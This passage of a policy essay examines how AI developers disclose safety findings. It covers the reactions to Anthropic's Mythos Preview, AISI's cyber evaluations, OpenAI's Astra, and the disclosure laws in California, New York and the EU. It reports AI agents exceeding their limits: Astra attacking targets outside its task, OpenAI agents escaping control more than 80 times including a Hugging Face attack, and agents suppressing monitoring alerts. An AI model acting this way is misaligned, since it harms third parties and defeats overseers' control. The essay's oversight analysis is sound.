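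Publishing instructions for an attack would do harm even if no one thought worse of the model or its developer. So would publishing a valuable training method, though mainly to the developer. But when a developer publishes only the fact that a model failed a safety test, most of the harm is to the reputation of the model or the developer. A developer that withholds such a fact on security grounds needs to explain how an attacker could use it.

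Many findings contain both kinds of information, and a developer can often separate them. Microsoft could have said who approved the launch of Bing Chat and what tests they had seen without describing the model's design. A developer can report that a model helped testers plan an attack on a power grid without publishing the plan. Security is a less convincing explanation if the developer withholds the conclusion too.

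The separation doesn't always work. Sometimes even a one-sentence conclusion is dangerous, for instance if attackers could learn from it that a particular defence doesn't work. A safety researcher may also need to know the trade secret itself, such as a design that makes a model's reasoning harder to read. In these cases the developer could tell a testing institute or an evaluator that has promised confidentiality. If the developer says a finding is too dangerous to make public but also won't show it to government officials with the right security clearance, officials should doubt that explanation.

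The danger also affects whom the developer should tell first. In the Medicare case, it was reasonable not to tell the public while the portal was online and vulnerable. But the same vulnerability was a reason to tell Services Australia at once, since only it could take the portal offline, so a security argument can't justify keeping the victim uninformed for a month.

Outsiders can also compare how a developer discloses reassuring and worrying results. Suppose it publishes detailed results when a model does badly at designing viruses, but withholds them when a model does well, citing the risk of misuse. This could be innocent, because a description of success is more useful to an attacker than a description of failure. The developer could remove most of the doubt by publishing the score and withholding the method in both cases. If it publishes only the reassuring scores, it is probably withholding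 the others to avoid alarming customers and regulators.

A ministry doesn't always have to work out why a developer is withholding results. If it is deciding whether a hospital may use a model, it can ask what the worst plausible hidden result would be and whether that would change the decision. An honest developer with a real trade secret may lose a contract this way. The developer will have to weigh the secret against the contract, which it can do better than the ministry.

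The most reliable test is one a developer agrees to before it knows the results. The developer could publish a list of planned tests and say which kinds of detail it will withhold, whatever the scores. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of each result on the day the result comes in. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the code, but if the developer later releases the file, anyone can check that it hasn't changed. Outsiders could count the fingerprints to see how many runs there had been, even if every score stayed secret.

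A developer could still run a test without registering it. An outside evaluator with access to the developer's computing records could look for unregistered tests. The evaluator could say whether the register was complete without publishing any test results or even understanding them.

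## When governments act on a developer's word

Anthropic used fingerprints of this kind in April 2026, when it announced a model that it considered too good at hacking to release. Within days, officials in several countries were warning banks about the model, though as far as the public record shows, they had never used it. Premise 4 is that governments must act before they can check a developer's account, and that they treat the account as a reason to act. Some of the April reactions fit this premise well, but others hardly fit it.

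### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, introduced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, 16 years old, was in a line of video software code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

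The makers of those programs had already fixed the flaws, so outsiders could examine them. For many of the other flaws, Anthropic published only a fingerprint and promised the details after a fix. A fingerprint can't show that a flaw is real or serious. On the day of the announcement, readers could check a few worked examples but had to take the company's word for the thousands of other flaws.

Anthropic gave the model to 11 named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay. Anthropic said it was not releasing the model more widely because other developers would soon have similar models and defenders needed a head start, and because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous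 outputs. It also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling to the public, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

### Who reacted, and what they knew

| Date in 2026 | Body | Reaction | What it had to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | US Treasury and Federal Reserve | Warn the heads of large banks | Anthropic's private briefings; no published independent result |
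| 10 April | White House | Says Anthropic has agreed to hold back release while officials study the risks | The same |
| By 12 April | Bank of England, Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and UK Treasury | Hold urgent talks with the national cybersecurity agency | Anthropic's account; AISI had access, but it is unclear what it had told them |
| 14 April | Governor of the Bank of England | Calls for regulators to understand the model quickly | The same |
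| 15 April | UK ministers | Write to business leaders | AISI's independent result |
| By 15 April | European Central Bank (ECB) | Prepares to question banks about their defences | No access and no test of its own |
| 17 April | European Commission | Says Anthropic must assess and reduce risks under the EU's code of practice | No access |
| Late April | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Writes to operators of essential services | AISI's result |
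| 13 May | ECB | Calls the model a "game-changer" | No access; AISI's result was public |
| 15 May | FCA, Bank of England and UK Treasury | Tell firms to prepare for AI-driven attacks | AISI's result |
| 9 July | Governor of the Bank of England | Sets out the risks and their limits for Parliament | AISI's results and contacts with banks and developers |

American officials reacted fastest. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met bank CEOs on the day of the announcement. Many of the CEOs were already in Washington for another event. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, later confirmed the meeting and said it was held to make sure the banks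 knew about the risks.

Anthropic had been discussing the model with US officials before the meeting, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell thinks the meeting "undoubtedly" reflected those discussions. That is plausible, but nobody has published what Anthropic showed the officials. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic persuaded government engineers by letting them watch the model work and draw their own conclusions, or whether Bessent and Powell deferred to the company by believing what they heard in a briefing.

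The bankers were in a weaker position than the officials. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article on a law journal's blog, points out that the meeting produced no written record and that the banks could not verify the grounds for the warning. The country's two most senior financial officials were relaying a company's claim, which made it more imposing but added no evidence. The only bank among Anthropic's named partners was JPMorganChase, whose chief executive couldn't attend. By 13 April, however, Wall Street banks had started testing the model themselves, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic’s Mythos With Banks* (2026).

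In Britain, Reuters (2026) relayed a report of the regulators' talks on 12 April. Two days later the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, told an audience in New York that Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", as quoted in Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). He added that much about the threat was still unknown, according to City AM's *Bank of England*. Bailey thought he had woken up to the news "last Friday", which was 10 April. Anthropic had made its announcement that Tuesday, and by Friday reports of the Washington meeting were in the news. He may have misremembered, but he could also have been responding partly to the Americans' reaction.

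By then AISI had tested the model. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that AISI had early access and could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models because it had been running cyber tests since 2023. In their open letter *AI cyber threats*, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told businesses that AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any it had assessed before. Ofcom cited the same evaluation but called the model "incrementally more capable", a description that would justify quite a different level of alarm.

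The European bodies had the least information to act on. Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026) describes supervisors gathering information about the model so that they could question banks. According to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic talks AI models with European Commission* (2026), the Commission relied on Anthropic's promise to follow the EU code, which covers risks from a service even if the company doesn't offer it in Europe.

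### What AISI confirmed

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview completed 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any of them.

The harder kind simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview couldn't finish a second simulation, which involved industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment.

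In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial simulation in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The rise from three successes to six on the 32-step attack is weak evidence of progress, because a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 37 per cent of the time if the two versions were equally good. The success on the industrial simulation is more convincing, because no model had finished it before.

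AISI's simulations had no defenders watching the network, and Mythos Preview was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. That uncertainty matters more to a finance ministry, since a large bank's systems are presumably neither small nor weakly defended.

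The evaluation also didn't test Anthropic's most striking claim, that Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in software people use. AISI instead measured how well the model attacked targets built for testing. The two abilities are related, so poor results on AISI's tests would have made Anthropic's claim hard to believe. But a ministry that wanted to know how many dangerous flaws the model had found in operating systems could still ask only Anthropic.

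Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update*, published on 22 May 2026, provided better evidence on that question. The model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. Of these, 1,752 had been reviewed, nearly all by six outside security firms. The reviewers found that 90.6 per cent were real flaws but confirmed only 62.4 per cent as high or critical. Besides raising false alarms, the model had therefore exaggerated the severity of more than a quarter of the reviewed findings.

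Anthropic projected from this that the scan had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws, assuming the reviewers had examined a typical sample. Outsiders could check far fewer of these. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75 and issued public notices about 65. Mozilla had separately fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. These figures make the April claims much more credible, but officials could not have seen them when the warnings began.

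### The case for doubt

Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, thought it was still unclear whether Mythos Preview was the threat Anthropic described because, as he correctly noted, AISI couldn't say how it would perform against a well-defended target. He also described the model as strong on isolated tasks and weaker on long chains of them. But AISI reported that the model's most significant improvement was on long chains, so his description could at best apply to real networks, which AISI hadn't tested.

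Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, argued that Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend. AISI's measurements give this some support. In November 2025 it estimated that the cyber capabilities of the best models were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. But by May, AISI said that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, and it wasn't clear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

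Even if Marcus was right, the warning could have been justified. Something that doubles every 4.7 months grows nearly sixfold in a year, so a model exactly on the trend could still be more than banks were ready for. His point is a stronger argument against the idea that officials needed Anthropic to warn them, because AISI could have issued much the same warning in February from its own figures.

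Outsiders could also try to reproduce Anthropic's results with other models, for example by giving an older model the code that contained one of the published flaws. If the older model spotted the flaw, this would show that recognising it didn't require Mythos Preview. The test would show less about whether the older model could have found the flaw in the full program, because the tester had already picked out the relevant code. For a fair comparison, both models would have to search the same large program, and the tester would have to count their false alarms as well as their successes.

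In April, AISI also evaluated GPT-5.5, a closer equivalent from a rival developer. Bailey (2026) cited the result in his July letter to Parliament as evidence that Mythos was no longer the only model of its kind. This supports Anthropic's prediction that other companies would soon catch up. It also means that by the summer officials no longer depended on one company for information about what such models could do.

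Anthropic had commercial reasons to describe its model as formidable, since its partners would become paying customers. In its announcement, it also called the new capabilities another reason for the US and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI, a policy that would suit an American developer. But Willison (2026), a programmer with no obvious stake in defending the restriction, wrote that day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that he thought it was justified.

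### Why they reacted

Ordinary precaution explains more of the reactions than any belief about Mythos Preview. Suppose a security review would cost the banks £10 million, and would prevent £1 billion in losses if Anthropic were right but none if it were wrong. The review is worth doing if there is more than a 1 per cent chance that Anthropic is right. A regulator who thought the company was almost certainly exaggerating could still order it without deferring to anyone.

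Most of the measures in the table were similarly modest. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses that the defences against AI-driven attacks were the same as those against ordinary ones. The FCA and its partners said in a footnote to their joint statement that it wasn't intended to introduce new expectations. On 22 April, a group of large financial institutions convened by the Bank of England said the industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). None of this required anyone to believe that Anthropic had transformed cyber risk.

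An expensive reaction is better evidence that a regulator believes a developer. In the ECB interview *Market fragmentation is banks’ real constraint* (2026), the senior supervisor Frank Elderson told banks to fix even minor flaws right away. Hurried fixes can take down a bank's systems, and when American Banker asked about this, an ECB spokesperson said that banks would have to rethink how much risk they would accept. If a measure could cost £200 million but save £1 billion if the danger is real, a regulator must think the danger at least 20 per cent likely for the measure to be worthwhile. The ECB therefore showed more confidence in the danger by recommending immediate fixes than it would have by holding a meeting.

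Elderson's remarks are also the clearest case of deference that may rest on control of access. He listed three ways in which Mythos was far ahead of existing tools, at least one of which AISI's April evaluation doesn't cover, and noted that euro area banks could not use the model. He suggested that those banks might learn something from how priorities were changing at banks with access. This resembles the invented case of Red and Blue, in which one team gained standing over an equally skilled one because a developer gave it access. Here, Anthropic's choice of who could use Mythos made a bank in New York worth watching for a bank in Frankfurt that may be just as competent.

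The Commission also lacked access to the model and tried to obtain it. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic by May. A spokesperson told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the Commission would secure access if needed once its enforcement powers began in August. Officials then planned a trip to San Francisco to ask in person, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). They would have had less reason to go if they were content to take Anthropic's word, though the Commission also wanted the model for defending European systems.

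Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic was ready at the beginning of June to give the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos. A month later, the agency still had no working access because of a US export ban, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Quartz (2026) relays reports that the US government had already blocked some of Anthropic's earlier attempts to give more organisations access, and it reportedly did much the same in the later dispute over Mythos 5.1.

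The British ministers' letter is the best example of a government relying on evidence it could check. Kendall and Jarvis cited AISI and told businesses that the government had an "independently verified" assessment. AISI had needed Anthropic's permission to test the model, but its tests let ministers rely on their own experts. By July, Bailey was also treating the company's figures with some care. He wrote that Anthropic "claimed" to have identified 23,019 candidate flaws, and told Parliament that success in simulations didn't show that a model could reliably attack well-defended targets.

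Anthropic's competence is the hardest explanation to test, because the company had both the expertise and the model. The Washington meeting is weak evidence for it. Bessent and Powell took the company's warning seriously in the same week that a federal appeals court refused, for the time being, to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. They may have respected Anthropic's engineers despite the administration's quarrel with the company, but they may also have acted because nobody else could tell them about the model, or because a meeting took little effort.

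Precaution doesn't explain why all this happened in April. AISI had measured the faster trend by February, yet the urgent meetings and letters followed Anthropic's announcement, and Bailey said the Bank's focus on the subject began with the arrival of Mythos. Part of the reason must be that a working model is more frightening than a measured trend. But only its developer could announce that such a model existed. Officials can investigate a claim without accepting it, so this attention falls short of informational authority, but it is still an influence that an equally able outsider couldn't have had.

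### Goldman's five grounds

Whether officials were right to rely on Anthropic is a separate question. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree, and proposed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, and the competing experts' credentials, interests and track records. A developer's control over a model affects each kind of evidence differently.

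Laypeople often can't follow experts' arguments, but Goldman thought they could still notice which expert was better at answering the other's objections. Control over access makes this comparison less reliable, because a critic who can't examine the model has trouble producing a detailed objection. The developer can then seem to have the stronger case when nobody has been able to challenge it properly. In April, sceptics could say that most of the thousands of flaws Anthropic reported might be trivial, but they could not identify any that were.

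Agreement from other experts supports a claim only if they have some independent way of telling whether it is true. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so the number of followers who agree with him adds no evidence. Suppose an official thinks Anthropic's claim is 50 per cent likely to be true. If a testing body would endorse the claim 80 per cent of the time when it was true and 20 per cent when it was false, its endorsement should raise her estimate to 80 per cent. If three central banks would repeat the claim equally often whether or not it was true, hearing it from all three should leave her estimate at 50 per cent.

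Control over access removes most of this independent agreement, and AISI's evaluation restored some of it. Bailey's remarks in New York probably didn't, and neither did the warning from Bessent and Powell, unless they had seen unpublished evidence. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic would brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance officials, at Bailey's request. The briefing could help more regulators prepare, but if they then agreed with the company's account, their agreement would not be a new reason to believe it.

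Goldman thought that track records might be a layperson's best evidence. A layperson who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Similarly, only specialists can assess a claim that software has a flaw, but a layperson can confirm it fairly easily once the software's maintainers fix the flaw and say so. A developer's control over an unreleased model delays this evidence until the model is released or the flaws are fixed, and for purely internal models, outsiders may never get it.

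Officials can still check a developer's credentials and interests. They can find out who works at Anthropic, what those people have published and how the company makes money without seeing Mythos Preview. But the developer's control over the model takes away most of the value of arguments and independent agreement, and officials have to wait for a track record on that model. They must therefore judge the developer by its general reputation and motives when they most need to know about one particular model.

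By this standard, the early American warning could reasonably rest on Anthropic's reputation because it required very little of the banks, whereas a costly rule would have needed stronger support. The British ministers had better grounds, though for a narrower claim than Anthropic's. Elderson's "game-changer" claim went somewhat beyond what independent testers had established by May, though much of his advice would have been sensible without Mythos. The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, acknowledged that month that lack of access put the ECB at a disadvantage, according to The Standard's *ECB urges banks to quickly prepare for AI assisted cyberattacks*.

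### OpenAI's warning about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its own safety rules. It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. The announcement went against OpenAI's immediate commercial interest because it threatened to delay a flagship product and invited government attention.

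OpenAI's claim was weaker than Anthropic's. Anthropic described what Mythos Preview had done and could give examples. OpenAI said only that its tests hadn't ruled out a dangerous ability, which might be true of a harmless model if the tests were poor. That makes the statement harder to dismiss as a boast, but calling a model's power "critical" is also flattering, and the claim might have been empty if OpenAI hadn't paused work. OpenAI gave something up by pausing, although outsiders couldn't see how much work had stopped or for how long.

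On 1 September, OpenAI cleared up the ambiguity in *Path to Astra* by saying that Astra was its first model at the critical level. It began offering Astra to selected customers two days later, less than four weeks after the original warning, so the delay to its sales was short. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests.

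Independent evidence came on 28 September. AISI had tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, and the model carried out an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. The figure for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. AISI measured what the model would do unasked, not whether it met OpenAI's definition of critical capability, but the result gave officials a reason to worry about Astra that didn't depend on OpenAI's motives.

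When OpenAI put Astra on sale, it also implied that its safeguards were good enough to contain a model it had just called critical. An official who believed the August warning because it clearly went against OpenAI's interests would not have that reason to believe this second claim, which clearly served them.

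## Disclosure required by law

If European officials doubted OpenAI's assurances about Astra, the European Commission could demand the company's documents and fine it for withholding them. The Commission has had these powers over developers since 2 August 2026. California has required some disclosures since January 2026, and New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Premises 2 and 3 are that the developer decides who may examine its model and which findings to publish. If those decisions are set by law instead, any authority the developer gained from making them should shrink.

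### Three laws

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how three laws treat models that never leave the company: California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act), New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act), and the EU AI Act. Companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

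| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Much the same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Makers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models posing "systemic risk" |
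| What they publish | A safety framework and a report on each new model | The same | A summary of the training content |
| What regulators receive | Quarterly summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | The same, plus a registration statement | Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk criteria; a safety framework; a detailed model report; incident reports |
| Main recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
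| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Anything before release? | Quarterly summaries | Quarterly summaries and registration | Notice to the AI Office |
| Internal use covered? | Yes, but key terms are undefined | Yes, with the same gap | Probably, with exceptions |
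| Who verifies | No independent body | No independent body | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Under both state laws, a developer must publish its report on a new model by the time it makes the model available to a third party. That deadline can fall well before release, because giving access to a few chosen customers is enough to trigger it. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its partners in April, so publishing the card that day may have been a legal duty as well as a choice.

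For models that stay inside the company, the state laws require only confidential summaries. Regulators don't receive the test data, methods or logs behind those summaries. Developers must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively".

Developers also decide when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then retrains a little every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, but if the company classes each daily change as minor, it has no duty to report until the next quarterly summary. The European code has a similar weakness, because it requires developers to reassess a model only when they have reasonable grounds to think their earlier safety case no longer holds.

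It is harder to tell which internal models EU law covers. Recital 97 of the AI Act, an explanatory passage, treats a model as on the market once its maker builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Because the Act's definition of "putting into service" includes a company's own use, Kwon and Casper conclude that the rules cover most models that companies use internally for real work. But the same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exempts a model that only helps its researchers, though a regulator could reply that the research is essential to the next product.

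The biggest difference is in who checks the reports. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) advised the state to "trust but verify" and noted that legislators in New York and Illinois were then considering bills with annual third-party audits. Neither SB 53 nor the final RAISE Act includes such an audit. California's law adopts most of the "trust" half of the advice and protects some whistleblowers.

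That protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report dangers anonymously inside the company, which must update them monthly on its investigation. The law also protects reports to the attorney general or federal authorities, but it doesn't mention outside evaluators. An employee who takes the same concern to METR, as OpenAI's dismissed researchers could have done, can't rely on the law's protection.

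SB 53 improves in one respect on the contracts that evaluators once signed. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from its published documents, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an attorney general who later suspects that a redaction hid a failed test can ask for the unredacted text.

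### Asking for facts a regulator doesn't have

Suppose a regulator hears a rumour that a company is using a very powerful model to do its research. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. To demand the company's records, the regulator must first establish jurisdiction by showing that the model is above this threshold, but only those records show how much computing power was used to train it. Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem.

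The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, far more than any of the three laws in the table gives a regulator automatically. The department could demand these only from developers it knew to ask. The bill's main sanction is to bar developers that don't comply from deploying a model outside the company, so a developer that used its model only internally could ignore the department for years.

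A regulator may lack the legal power to ask for information, or it may have the power but not know that there is anything to ask about. The first problem is easier to solve than Kwon and Casper suggest. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers refused to give a federal labour agency their records, partly because they denied that the wage law covered them. The US Supreme Court ruled that the agency could have the records without first proving that the law covered the publishers. A legislature can give an AI regulator the same power to investigate whether a company is covered.

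California's SB 53 requires developers to report without being asked, but it doesn't create a register of covered companies, so the state must notice for itself when one sends nothing. This matters little for OpenAI or Anthropic, which the state already knows about, but it could matter for a company that trains a large model for its own use, such as trading.

New York's RAISE Act requires a large developer to file a statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that registration would begin in November. New York can use the register to see which companies to watch, but Kwon and Casper point out that it doesn't list the companies' internal models or show how capable those models are.

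An EU rule comes closest to solving the problem that regulators must already know about a model before they can ask about it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that a developer must notify the AI Office when a model meets the criteria for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model meets them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the developer has two weeks to give notice from the time it knows that the model has reached the threshold or will reach it. Because companies plan large training runs in advance, the two weeks can start before training ends. The Commission can then learn that a model exists without a rumour, leak or product launch.

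The notice requirement works only for models that the Act covers, so a developer that relied on the exemption for internal processes might never send a notice. A dishonest developer could also stay silent. But the developer, which has the facts, is the one that must disclose first, and an official who later discovers the model can show that the notice was missing without proving anything about the model's abilities.

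### The Commission's first requests

In May 2026 the European Commission still depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. OpenAI had offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but talks with Anthropic about Mythos were moving slowly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission's powers took effect in August, and it sent its first formal requests for information less than a month later.

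According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission sent two sets of requests for information on 29 August. In one, it asked developers about safety and security, independent evaluations of their models, and how they monitor a model once customers have it. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and deadline of each request, and it can fine companies for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

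The Commission didn't publicly name the recipients, but AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. It also reports how Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, responded to industry warnings that AI might one day wipe out humanity. She said the warnings could be marketing, but that a company which says its system is very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market.

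Virkkunen's answer avoids the difficulty that officials faced in the spring, because she could demand the documents without deciding whether the developers were sincere. She had no reason to admire their models if they were exaggerating, and she could treat the claims as a reason to restrict the models if they weren't.

On 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). It may have learned facts that the companies had never volunteered, but it had announced none. The public had so far learned something about the Commission's priorities from the requests, but very little about any model.

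etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying the German technology site Heise, reports that the Commission was building secure test environments so it wouldn't have to rely on developers' statements alone. It was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. The AI Office can legally require an evaluation, but its staff will probably still need a developer's engineers to explain how a model is set up and which version they are looking at.

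### Washington's demand and California's lawsuit

The US government's demand has a weaker legal basis. When President Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, Congress had not passed a frontier AI law like the ones in the table. A month earlier, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general had urged Congress in writing to regulate, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

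Developers still have good reason to comply with the demand for incident reports, because the US government had already used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. But no report made in response appears to be public. The same administration had stopped its own testing centre from publishing assessments, so it could receive incident reports without sharing what it learns.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this was more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going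 rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published six incidents in September as the first reports under a new disclosure scheme.

This is the best example so far of an investigation revealing something a developer hadn't volunteered to the public. Bonta's office served a subpoena at the end of September, but OpenAI had also briefed the office several times, and it is unclear from accounts of the complaint whether the number came from the subpoena or the briefings.

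The number of incidents is also hard to interpret. Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. These may not all be attacks, since an agent can escape control without attacking anybody, for example by sending messages on a channel it was told not to use. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as Hugging Face. Outsiders can't tell whether all 80 were break-ins or whether a few were break-ins and the rest were small violations.

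*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office sent OpenAI detailed questions and says the company hasn't answered them. The complaint, as quoted by The Vanguard USA from a CyberScoop report, says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. No court has tested either account, but if the state's is roughly right, the subpoenas alone told officials little beyond what OpenAI was willing to share.

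A lawsuit gives the state stronger tools. Each side must normally hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who advised on the California Report, thinks this could produce a fuller account of what happened (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Myrow, who covers Silicon Valley's court cases, agrees that lawsuits can show what companies do behind the scenes, unless the parties settle before trial. Fifteen more states have told OpenAI to preserve its records, including everything related to earlier intrusions by its models (*MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face*, 2026).

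Bonta relied on public nuisance and California's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53, the state's main law on frontier AI. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore lose control of its agents repeatedly without having to report any of the incidents under SB 53.

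The money at stake may be small. California wants $2,500 for each violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000, but it could count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

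The suit could also make developers less candid. Associated Press reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts, as well as its research finding that more capable models were harder to supervise. A rival's lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to publish such findings. This is a fair objection to relying on lawsuits alone, and a good argument for a general duty to report, because a company can't be punished for being more candid than its rivals if they all have to disclose the same facts.

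### What the oil companies knew

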